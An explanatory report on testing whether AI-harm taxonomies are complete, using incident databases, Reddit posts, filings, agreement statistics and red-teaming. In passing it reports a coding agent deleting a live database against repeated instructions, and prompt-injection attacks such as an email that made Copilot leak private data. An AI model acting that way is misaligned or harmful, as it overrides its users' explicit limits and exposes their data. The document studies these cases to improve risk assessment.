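| Unequal performance across groups | 20% | 17% |
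| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12% | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | No subdomain | 5% |
| AI welfare and rights | 2% | 3% |

Only three of the 63 frameworks that the team could code in the 2025 version mentioned multi-agent risks, and only two mentioned AI welfare. An assessor who picked a framework at random would very probably have no category for either. Popular frameworks cover only somewhat more subdomains than average. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy had 668 citations on Google Scholar by March 2025 but covers only 13 of the 24 subdomains. The taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues has 314 detailed categories but covers only 11 subdomains.

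These percentages depend partly on how finely the MIT team divided the risks. The average framework touches 66% of the seven broad domains, about twice the typical share of subdomains. A brief mention also counts as much as a thorough treatment. A low score may reflect a narrow purpose. For example, a survey of research on AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) covers three subdomains, or 13%.

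Coders can also hide a gap in a taxonomy by putting a risk in the nearest available category. In 2023, Coghlan and a colleague published a framework of the ways AI harms animals. The MIT coders marked it as covering one subdomain, environmental harm, whose definition concerns the energy use of data centres and the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware. Animal suffering on an automated farm would fit that definition badly. A stricter coder might have concluded that the MIT taxonomy had no category for harm to animals.

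HARM66+ does have one, but it lacks the MIT taxonomy's clear category for AI welfare. If both kinds of harm are within scope, each list has a gap that the other fills. The other differences are less significant, because several of the MIT taxonomy's extra categories, such as lack of transparency and competition between developers, are mostly causes of harm rather than harms.

### Omissions that lists share

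If one framework includes a harm and another with the same scope has no place for it, the second framework is incomplete. This follows even if people disagree about how likely the harm is. Combining the frameworks into a single list, their union, fixes every such gap.

When MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, announced the repository, Slattery worried that people who relied on incomplete overviews would "develop collective blind spots". Combining frameworks fills the gaps that only some of them have, but comparing them cannot reveal risks that all of them omit.

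Multi-agent risks are the clearest example. The first 43 frameworks in the MIT repository produced no subdomain for them, and neither did the 13 that the team added next with the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). A builder using Nickerson's conditions could have taken that as a sign to stop, because the latest round had added no categories. But the next update included Hammond's paper and added the subdomain.

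The first 43 frameworks probably missed these risks because the research they drew on paid little attention to them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which introduced Hammond's paper, notes that most research and policy discussion had focused on single agents or less advanced AI. Some of the older frameworks may have mentioned interacting systems, but the coders could not have recorded this under a subdomain that did not yet exist. Even so, users of the 2024 taxonomy would have had no heading to remind them of the problem.

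Adding more frameworks catches fewer missing risks when the frameworks share sources. Suppose each framework had a 5% chance of mentioning some risk, independently of the others. The chance that all 41 frameworks the MIT team could code in 2024 would miss it is about 12% (0.95⁴¹ ≈ 0.12). That chance is usually higher if the frameworks borrow from each other or rely on the same research. This dependence also reduces the reliability of statistical methods that use the overlap between lists to estimate how many items are missing.

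A category may be in the union because of a single document. In the 2024 version, a 2016 conference paper by Meek and colleagues was the only framework that mentioned AI welfare. If the search had missed that paper, the taxonomy would probably have had no such subdomain, and nearly every framework's coverage score would have been slightly higher. Coverage therefore looks better than it is when every included framework omits the same harm. Scores also change when subdomains are added. Weidinger's 13 subdomains would be 57% of the original 23 but are 54% of the current 24, although Weidinger's taxonomy has not changed.

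A comparison is more likely to expose shared omissions if one of the lists comes from different material. Someone could produce such a list by starting from the ethical theories that Khan and Prithula used and deriving harms from them. A utilitarian, for example, would ask which beings can suffer and how AI might affect each of them. That question leads to animals, which have no clear place in the MIT taxonomy, and to AI systems that might be able to suffer, which have no clear place in HARM66+. An assessor could identify both without having seen either list.

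## Tests against recorded incidents and user reports

Real cases of harm can reveal gaps that all existing taxonomies share. In this kind of test, researchers collect cases and try to place each one in a category. They then look at which cases fit badly, which end up under "other" and which categories stay empty.

If a coder tries every category in a taxonomy and none fits an incident, the taxonomy is missing a category. For example, several magazines have closed their online submission portals because AI-generated work was overwhelming their editors. This fits poorly under misinformation, because the trouble was the number of submissions rather than whether they were true. It fits no better under job loss, since the editors had more work than before.

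A taxonomy can also have a gap in emphasis, where it has a suitable category but the people who write about risk give it less attention than the records seem to justify. Only a missing category makes a taxonomy incomplete, but a gap in emphasis can still lead assessors to spend their time on the wrong things. Many of the blind spots researchers have reported in lists of AI harms are gaps in emphasis.

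Categories with no matching incidents or reports are harder to interpret, because the harm may be imaginary, rare, unreported or still to come, and the records look the same in all four cases.

### The main incident databases

Three general databases supply most of the cases for these tests. Volunteer editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database and group news reports about the same event into one incident. AIAAIC, whose records Abercrombie and colleagues used, also relies on human reviewers, while the OECD's monitor uses software to collect and group news stories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller catalogue that covers only AI agents and similar autonomous systems.

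| Database | Size in 2026 | Where cases come from | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,600 | Public submissions, checked by editors | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system |
| AIAAIC | Over 2,000 | Public sources and submissions, checked by hand | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm; also controversies |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Over 17,000 | News reports, grouped by software | Actual harms and potential ones |
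| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, checked by hand | Agent failures, attacks, vulnerabilities and research demonstrations |

*Move Fast and Mend Things* gives the sizes of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) puts AIAAIC at over 2,000 incidents.

The totals overlap and count different things. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three general databases, removed duplicates and screened out OECD reports without actual harm or AI involvement. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them, far below its own total, partly because the monitor also collects hazards.

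The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, including those from CSET and MIT, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. There is therefore no overall figure for how many of its incidents each taxonomy can classify.

### One new harm in 499 incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, tested a list of harms by hand against 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, drawn from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Their starting list merged a 2023 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues with the one by Abercrombie and colleagues. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement. They could add or revise categories when an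 incident did not fit, so the coding could reveal gaps in the starting list.

The final taxonomy had 41 harms in 12 categories. Only one harm, the one that affected the magazines, was absent from the earlier literature the team had reviewed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems" and found it in 26 incidents, about 5% of the total. Earlier lists included the gradual loss of human creativity, but not the immediate burden on people who have to separate human work from machine-made work. The team also expanded privacy from a single harm into a category, which added detail but didn't fill a gap.

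Finding one new harm in 499 incidents is fairly good evidence that existing lists, taken together, include most of the harms from generative AI that reach the news. It is weaker evidence about any single list, because Li's team began with two. The team may also have missed some harms that were on neither list, because it recorded at most two harms per incident, choosing the most severe.

Another rule counted only people and their institutions as victims. In one incident, a user had a dog put down after a chatbot convinced them to. The report did not establish whether this was the wrong decision. The coders assumed the worst and recorded serious harm to the user, but under the rule they could not count the dog as a victim.

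The published taxonomy also leaves out every harm on the starting list that the coders never used. The full codebook, which is public, is a better choice for an assessor who wants a checklist that includes anticipated harms.

The same kind of test can expose a much larger gap. Popchanovska and colleagues tested a separate MIT taxonomy, which sorts the measures people take against AI risks into 23 subcategories drawn from 13 published frameworks. The team extracted the responses described in 6,893 news articles about AI incidents and assigned 23,994 labels to those responses. About 40% of the labels belonged to subcategories the team had to add, including some for lawsuits, regulatory enforcement, and companies that avoided or denied the problem. Frameworks of good practice wouldn't list denial, so a taxonomy built from them was bound to miss it. Lists of harms don't have this weakness, which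 may partly explain why Li's team found so little to add.

### "Other" and "out of scope" in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate records about AI agents and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. They then compared the records with a list of ten security risks for agents published by OWASP, which produces guidance on software security. They marked 36 records as out of scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems that do not use generative AI. They assigned each of the other 451 to at least one of the ten risks.

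Marking those 36 records separately is good practice, because under "other" they might have looked like gaps in the OWASP list, which was not meant to cover them. But the perfect score for the remaining records is weaker evidence than it looks, and the team warns that coverage is not independent validation. Fixed rules alone assigned the codes for 175 records, and the average record has more than two codes. The codes are also broad; for example, one covers any agent that uses a permitted tool unsafely.

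The registry also sorts its records by how the trouble started, using seven named groups and "other". This time 113 records ended up in "other". If coverage is the share of in-scope records that fit a named category, the two results are:

OWASP risks: 451 / 451 = 100%

Ways the trouble started: (487 − 113) / 487 ≈ 77%

The records are nearly the same in both calculations, so the difference comes mostly from the categories and from how the team assigned them.

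The team learned more from the registry when they used it to check InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker who hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the cases cover only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system. The registry contains 92 failures in which no attacker was involved, and 87 of them did real harm. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for this kind of failure, but could have found the missing category from a single recorded incident.

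Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry collects. They exclude deepfakes, bias audits and disputes over training data from the registry, so it can't be used to test whether a taxonomy covers those.

### Fraud as a gap in emphasis

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with the harms in incident records. Developers' descriptions of risk came from model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Of 461,181 cards, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections contained only the unfilled template. The team used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest, and 2,863 risks remained after they removed duplicates.

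The researchers' risks were 967 entries from an early version of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The harms were the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025, about half its present size. The team sorted all three sets into the seven MIT domains. These are the five domains for which they give figures for all three:

| MIT domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
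| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Of the developers' risks, 44% fell in the domain of discrimination and toxicity and 37% in system safety and limitations. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation.

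This is a gap in emphasis. The team could count the frauds only because the MIT taxonomy, which other researchers had compiled from research frameworks, already had a subdomain for them. A list also needs only one entry to cover fraud, however common fraud is. Dividing privacy into ten finer entries would lower fraud's share of the list without removing anything. The developers' percentages have a further problem. The comparison counted all 37,401 mentions, so a warning that developers copied onto a thousand cards would count a thousand times.

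The finding is more serious for individual model cards, because a person choosing a model usually reads one card rather than the developers' combined list, which includes malicious use. One card for a video-generation model mentions the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". Someone who read only that card might never think of scams like the one that used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

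It is also hard to establish how much emphasis each domain should get, because its share of incidents varies between studies. When Allmendinger and colleagues sorted their 9,001 incidents into the same seven domains, 43% fell under malicious actors and misuse, almost twice the share that Rao's team had found. System safety and limitations accounted for 13%, compared with 24% in the earlier study. The later study covers more recent incidents and uses two more databases, and either difference could account for much of the change. An assessor who matched a checklist to one study's proportions would have to rework it to match the other's.

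### Forced choices and coarse categories

Requiring coders to choose a category for every case can hide a gap in a taxonomy. Rao's team also sorted the risks that developers listed in their model cards with the DeepMind taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which has no category for a system's own failures and limitations. Some of the risks had no clear place, and the team put them all under representation and toxicity, which grew to over 62% of the total. Many of the listed risks are technical, such as a limit on how much text a model can handle, but anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that developers worry mainly about offensive or biased output.

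The team had the language model classify each risk three times and kept only the categories it chose at least twice. That removes random errors, but a poor choice that the model repeats still passes the check. A better safeguard would be to let coders answer "none of these" and have them record how well each case fits.

Coarse categories hide gaps in much the same way. Allmendinger and colleagues treated companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as lists of risks and checked them against incidents. Companies must use these filings to tell investors about the risks that matter to their business. The study collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. Language models were used to assign each incident, and each relevant passage in the filings, to one of the 24 MIT subdomains.

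In half of the 1,901 cases, no company involved had disclosed the relevant type of risk, either before the incident or in its next filing. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned harmful content. That month, changes to Google's search algorithms also cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but the filings did not mention that type of harm.

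The filings did not mention the relevant type of risk for 33% of system failures and 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of reliable information. This gap in categories follows from the filings' purpose, because the law requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors. The gap would be a serious fault only in a list meant to protect the public.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with broader categories:

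| How closely the filing had to match the incident | System failures missed | Harms to society missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same subdomain (24) | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 20% | 33% |

The filings had not changed. With seven domains, a company that warned investors about inaccurate chatbot answers was also counted as disclosing damage to the whole information ecosystem, because both risks fall under misinformation.

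Even the 24 subdomains can be too coarse. Two language models independently checked 94 matches between incidents and filings, and each rejected five. One rejected match paired an incident about Tesla's factory robots performing poorly with passages about its cars. Both belong under the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness".

Allmendinger and colleagues also identified 32 incidents whose victims they call "more-than-human". They suggest that a taxonomy built from incidents could separate such harms from environmental ones. This supports the suspicion that the MIT taxonomy has no good place for harm to animals, since the coders had to put real cases in categories meant for something else.

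### Harms that Reddit users describe

Press reports miss many harms, and companies' monitoring misses some too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Complaints on social media are another source of harm reports, and *Move Fast and Mend Things*, by researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh, is the largest attempt to build a harm taxonomy from them.

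The researchers collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a small Google language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to pick out about 575,000 that described harm from AI or serious worry about it. The model summarised each post and listed the problems mentioned in it, which produced 1.6 million short descriptions. It then merged similar descriptions in batches until 43,000 remained. The researchers gave the model the 20,000 that appeared in the most posts and told it to arrange them in two levels, which produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The computing for the whole process cost about $3,500.

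General frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, although a post could belong to several. Errors and fabrications accounted for 16% and psychological distress for 14%. Li's team found a very different mix in the press, where only five of 499 incidents involved emotional distress as such and one involved addiction. Most of Li's incidents hurt people who had not used the AI system themselves, whereas more than 70% of the Reddit posts were about harm to the person writing. A taxonomy tested against only one of these sources could therefore miss harms that are common in the other.

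In a hand check of 100 posts, 30% of those the filter had accepted were not about AI harm. The researchers report that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts, but the true figure may be well below that because they checked equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, while the filter had rejected about nine times as many as it accepted. The published scores imply that one of the 50 rejected posts they checked was wrongly rejected. At that rate, the filter would have missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts among the 5.1 million it rejected, though a single post is very weak evidence for this estimate.

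To test their taxonomy, two of the researchers judged whether the Reddit categories covered each of MIT's 24 subdomains. They found 13 fully covered, eight partly covered and three not covered at all: environmental harm, AI welfare and rights, and the concentration of power.

Some of the partial matches are generous. The researchers counted competition between AI developers as partly covered because Reddit users complain about exaggerated marketing. They also counted multi-agent risks as partly covered because the taxonomy has a subcategory for single agents that run out of control. A stricter judge could easily have rated both "not covered".

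Reddit users discussed the three missing subjects, but too rarely for the model to create separate categories for them. The researchers had also dropped more than half of the merged descriptions because they were less common. A taxonomy based on frequency can therefore omit severe harms that few people mention.

### Whether MIT's list lacks the harms found on Reddit

The 13 full matches show how much of the MIT taxonomy the Reddit taxonomy covers, not the reverse. The researchers name four harms that they say are missing from the MIT taxonomy, but they did not check each of their own 47 subcategories against it. Their appendix lists the matches they made for each MIT subdomain, so readers can do part of that check themselves.

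| Harm found on Reddit | Closest MIT subdomains | Absent or only coarser? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that set gig workers' pay and ratings unfairly | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Coarser |
| Companies that train models on users' data without proper consent | Compromise of privacy; devaluation of human effort | Coarser |
| Employers that impose AI tools before they work well enough | Decline in employment quality; lack of capability or robustness | Mostly coarser |
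| Grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion | Overreliance and unsafe use | Probably absent |

The appendix itself matches the gig workers' complaints to MIT's subdomain on inequality and the quality of employment, so the MIT taxonomy already covers them. It also matches the use of people's data for training to the devaluation of human effort. That match fits an artist whose style a model copies better than a user whose private messages end up in training data. MIT's subdomain on privacy would cover the second case, because it includes obtaining sensitive information.

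Reddit posts about premature adoption have no subcategory of their own. Many are classified under misleading claims by AI companies, and they describe managers who order staff to use tools that create extra work. MIT's subdomain on the quality of employment fits those employees' situation reasonably well, but few assessors would think to ask about unfinished software after reading its name.

Grief over losing an AI companion is the best candidate for a real gap, and the appendix does not match it to any MIT subdomain. The overreliance subdomain includes emotional dependence, but a person can miss a companion without having used it unsafely. About 8,500 posts described such grief. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o. More than half came from three forums, so the grief may be intense but not widespread.

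Describing a category too broadly can lead companies to overlook harms within it. The researchers found four kinds of privacy complaint, including opt-out settings that reset after an update. A company with only "privacy" on its checklist might test for leaks and never look at its settings. This is a good reason to add examples under the MIT subdomains, but it doesn't show that the taxonomy is incomplete.

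The Reddit-based taxonomy is a fairly independent check on expert lists, because the researchers did not give the model an existing taxonomy to start from. But they used earlier categories from incident databases when they designed the summaries, and the model's training data probably included published taxonomies. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population. The researchers expect their taxonomy to under-represent harms to older people, women, non-English speakers and marginalised communities.

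### Harms that leave no record

Incident databases depend on what people choose to publish. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% themselves. The press prefers newsworthy harms, and Li and colleagues add that people may hide their unauthorised use of AI at work or university. A single source can also distort a small database. One website about security research supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis by Kumar's team, and none of the 75 involved actual harm.

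Gradual harms without a reportable event are harder to capture in incident records. Generative AI's effects on employment have had enormous public attention, yet Li's team found job loss in only one of the 499 incidents. Excessive energy consumption also appeared once. The team chose not to guess at long-term effects, so it counted an incident in which a model copied an artist's work as a loss of rights, not as part of a slow decline in artists' incomes.

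User reports fill some of this gap. Job displacement has its own subcategory among the Reddit reports, because people know when they have lost work and often have a view of the cause. Environmental harm rarely appears in either source, perhaps because few people can trace a higher electricity bill or a drier river to a particular AI system. To find such harms, an assessor needs statistics on employment, energy and water rather than a longer list of incidents.

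Neither incident records nor user reports can document a catastrophe that has not happened. Suppose some type of AI disaster occurs on average once every 50 years. The chance that ten years of records contain no example is e^(−10/50), or about 82%, so an assessor should expect an empty category even if the danger is real. Reddit posts describe such disasters only as fears. The researchers kept hypothetical harms only when the writer was clearly distressed, and the taxonomy lists them under anxiety.

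The Agent Incident Registry partly solves this by including failures that researchers demonstrated or reported before anyone exploited them. Only five of these 285 records involved harm to a real person or organisation. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything. Assessors can learn from such a finding before anyone is harmed, but these records cover only failures that somebody thought to look for.

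## Agreement between people and models who classify the same case

Every coverage figure from incident records depends on someone deciding which category each case belongs in. If two trained readers decide differently, the figure depends on who did the reading. Suppose two people classify the same 100 incidents, and each reports 90% coverage because 90 incidents fit a named category and 10 fit none. If the 10 that one person couldn't place are all different from the other's 10, only 80 incidents fit a category according to both people, while all 100 fit one according to at least one of them. The two people may also have put those 80 incidents in different categories.

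According to *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with MIT's. They agreed on 21 of MIT's 24 subdomains (87.5%) and settled the other three by discussion, so either researcher working alone could have published slightly different totals.

### Cohen's kappa and its weighted form

Two people who assigned categories at random would still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, probably the most popular measure of agreement, corrects for this:

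κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. If both use five categories equally often, chance agreement is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20. If they agree on 70% of cases, kappa is (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

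Kappa can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. In part of the Reddit study, two researchers checked whether a model had correctly identified who was harmed in each of 14 posts. They agreed on 12 posts (86%), yet kappa was zero. This happens if one researcher accepted all 14 of the model's labels and the other accepted 12. Someone who answered "correct" every time without reading the posts would also have agreed with the second researcher on 12. Gwet's AC₁, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.835 for the same judgements. Because kappa is sensitive to the mix of cases, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing its values across studies.

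Ordinary kappa also treats all disagreements as equally serious, which makes little sense for an ordered scale. The EU AI Act has four levels of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Two people who choose "high" and "unacceptable" are closer than two who choose "minimal" and "unacceptable". Quadratic weighted kappa numbers the levels from 1 to 4 and squares the gap between the two ratings, so a gap of one level counts as 1 and a gap of three levels counts as 9:

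κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap with the same ratings paired at random)

Suppose one reviewer rates two of ten incidents as minimal, two as limited, four as high and two as unacceptable. A second reviewer agrees on seven but rates one minimal incident as limited, one high incident as unacceptable and one unacceptable incident as high. The average squared gap between their ratings is 0.3, compared with 1.86 for random pairing, so weighted kappa is about 0.84. If the second reviewer had rated that minimal incident as unacceptable, the two would still agree on seven incidents, but weighted kappa would drop to about 0.46.

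### The MIT AI Incident Tracker pilot

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database because there are too many for people to review. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two people who had backgrounds in AI research. They classified the same ten incidents under five taxonomies: the severity of the harm, the EU AI Act risk level, and the MIT taxonomies of causes, domains and subdomains.

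The two people each worked alone from the raw reports. They followed the same instructions as the models and could not use anything else they knew about the incidents. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act. Landis and Koch's widely used scale labels these "fair" and "moderate", but the labels mean little. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of child care, points out that Landis and Koch themselves called their guidelines completely arbitrary. The kappa for severity may be low partly because each incident was rated for ten types of harm. Most incidents probably involved only a few of these, which would make one rating much more common than the rest.

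The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. MIT compared each model's agreement with this consensus to the two people's original agreement with each other:

| Taxonomy | Ratings per reviewer | Models with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several matched or beat the human level; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 did so most clearly |
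| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Much worse than the human level; four of the eight scored below chance |
| Causes | 30 | All eight comfortably above the human level |
| Domains | 10 | Most close to the human level; Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly above it |
| Subdomains | 10 | Some below the human level, by about one incident |

The four models that scored below chance on the EU AI Act were Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Across all models and versions of the instructions, 43% of the wrong ratings were too high and 57% too low, so raising or lowering every rating would not have fixed the problem.

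MIT instead asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations for their ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tried them separately and then together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer 94% of the time when the team ran it three times on the same incident. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%.

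The improvement is encouraging, but the team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents used to test them. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks. Chance also seems to have affected the results. The clarifications concerned only the EU AI Act, yet Opus 4.6 also improved on subdomains, from just below the human level to at least matching it. One incident moving to a different subdomain could account for that change.

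Ten cases can settle very little. Suppose a model matches the consensus on seven of them. A common formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model matches the human classification in seven of ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The model could therefore disagree with people more often than it agrees, or agree in almost nine cases out of ten. With 70 matches in 100, the interval would be 60% to 78%.

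The human level is also easy to reach. Suppose the two reviewers agreed on seven incidents and settled each of the other three in favour of one of them. On average, they would match the consensus on 8.5 incidents, so a model that matched it on only seven would reach the "human level" while doing worse than the average reviewer. That comparison favours the reviewers because they wrote the consensus, so a third person who took no part in the discussion would provide a fairer standard.

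The pilot provides even less evidence about coverage. It used ten incidents with one subdomain each, so at least 14 of the 24 subdomains had no case. The team chose the sample to include every domain, so an incident that fitted no category was unlikely to enter it. The models also had to pick one category each time, so they had no way to report such an incident.

### Annotation tests in other studies

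Abercrombie and colleagues measured agreement in their nine rounds of annotation with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators and copes with missing answers. It compares the disagreement between annotators, Dₒ, with the disagreement that chance would produce, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Their annotation tool calculated alpha for each incident and drew a diagram of the annotators' choices, but their paper gives no alpha values, so readers cannot tell whether agreement rose over the nine rounds, as the group expected. The group also had not tested the taxonomy on anyone outside it. People who have spent months discussing a set of definitions will probably agree more than newcomers who have only read them.

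In the Reddit study, two researchers judged whether all, some or none of the categories a model had assigned to each of 60 posts were correct. They agreed on 71.7% of the posts, but kappa was only 0.309, which implies that they would have agreed on about 59% by chance. Quadratic weighting raised kappa to 0.47, and Gwet's AC₁ was 0.645. The level of agreement therefore looks very different depending on which score is reported.

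In the study of model cards, the model's categories matched people's on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Rao and colleagues also tested the model on the MIT AI Risk Repository, where it matched the original coders on 83% of entries. Yet when the team reviewed the model's classifications in the finished catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. They may have disagreed less often in this review partly because they had tidied the catalogue, but also because people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown, even if they would have chosen another. The Reddit researchers were also checking a model's answers, so their agreement might have been lower if they had classified the cases without seeing those answers.

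### Three causes of disagreement and their remedies

Disagreements have at least three causes: vague definitions, cases that belong in several categories, and reports that leave out necessary facts. A team can often tell which cause applies by asking each annotator whether the other's answer would also be acceptable and what further information would change their own answer.

The remedy for vague definitions is to rewrite them and add examples. CSET's four-part test for AI harm does this by breaking one broad judgement into smaller ones, such as whether the harm is directly linked to the system's behaviour. According to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and others then review their work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that questions about the circumstances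 of each harm also made CSET's annotators more consistent, but their classifications still varied, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences.

Some cases fit more than one category, and better definitions don't resolve the disagreements that result. One entry in the MIT repository covers the risk that AI-generated content can spread falsehoods, discrimination and private information. The MIT coders put it under discrimination and toxicity, while the model used by Rao's team put it under misinformation. The sensible remedy is to allow several labels, as Abercrombie and colleagues do. MIT suggests having models score how relevant each of the seven domains is to an incident. Either method keeps information that a single label would lose, but it also requires a rule for scoring annotators' partial agreement, such as when one records a privacy loss and another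 records both privacy and financial losses.

Missing detail in incident reports is harder to fix. Paeth and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database relies mainly on public sources, which often omit technical details or the number of people harmed. Some reports on Tesla's Autopilot group crashes together without enough detail to tell them apart. Even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, because companies may not keep the necessary logs and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.

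Annotators can at least record how sure they are. With the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which the database uses to classify the causes of incidents, they mark each annotation as "known" or "potential" and record the supporting text and their reasoning. Abercrombie and colleagues similarly mark a harm as "actual" only if the sources explicitly state that it happened. Two annotators can then see when they agree on the kind of harm but disagree on whether it occurred.

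In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, a check of the MIT tracker, Mylius (2025) estimated that his tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Some gaps were much wider. He traced these partly to sparse or inconsistent reports, and more careful definitions of severity would not have supplied the missing facts. The tool therefore also rates its confidence in its analysis of each incident, so users can set the doubtful ones aside.

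### Why perfect agreement does not show completeness

Disagreement can indicate a missing category. If annotators scatter similar cases across several headings and none of them is satisfied with the result, the cases may need their own heading. But agreement doesn't show that a taxonomy is complete. If a taxonomy has no category for harm to animals but its manual tells annotators to file such cases under environmental harm, two careful annotators could reach perfect agreement (a kappa of 1). Removing the instruction might lower their agreement without making the taxonomy any less complete.

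## What red-teaming shows about coverage

Measuring agreement between coders rarely reveals a missing category, because coders see only the cases someone gives them. Red-teaming produces new cases and can do so before anyone gets hurt. How the team looked for those cases determines whether they test the taxonomy as well as the AI system.

A red team can take a taxonomy and try to produce an example of every category in it, which tests the system against the harms already listed. If the taxonomy has no category for grief over a withdrawn AI companion, nobody on the team has a reason to look for it, and the team's report will have the same gap. A red team can also look for anything harmful and sort the findings afterwards. A finding that fits no category shows that the taxonomy is incomplete, just as a recorded incident would.

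### Searching with a list and without one

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic ran an open-ended red-teaming exercise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ganguli's team asked participants to "make the AI behave badly". The team suggested some topics but let participants judge what counted as bad. In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a more structured method called STAR, which generates specific instructions for each red-teamer so that the team's effort spreads across a planned range of risks. This keeps red-teamers from concentrating on the same easy areas, but the planners still choose which risks to include.

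Several recent studies measure coverage only against a fixed list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores its tool by how many of six threat categories it triggers. A tool could trigger all six and miss every harm outside them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 benchmarks and classed 170 (81%) as testing "known knowns", risks that researchers are aware of and already understand. It notes that even benchmarks built by automated search look for new examples of understood risks.

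A category can also have many tests that are all alike. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), nine of 40 benchmarks deal mainly with multi-agent safety, a risk that very few published frameworks mention. All nine use closed test environments and give the agents only limited tools.

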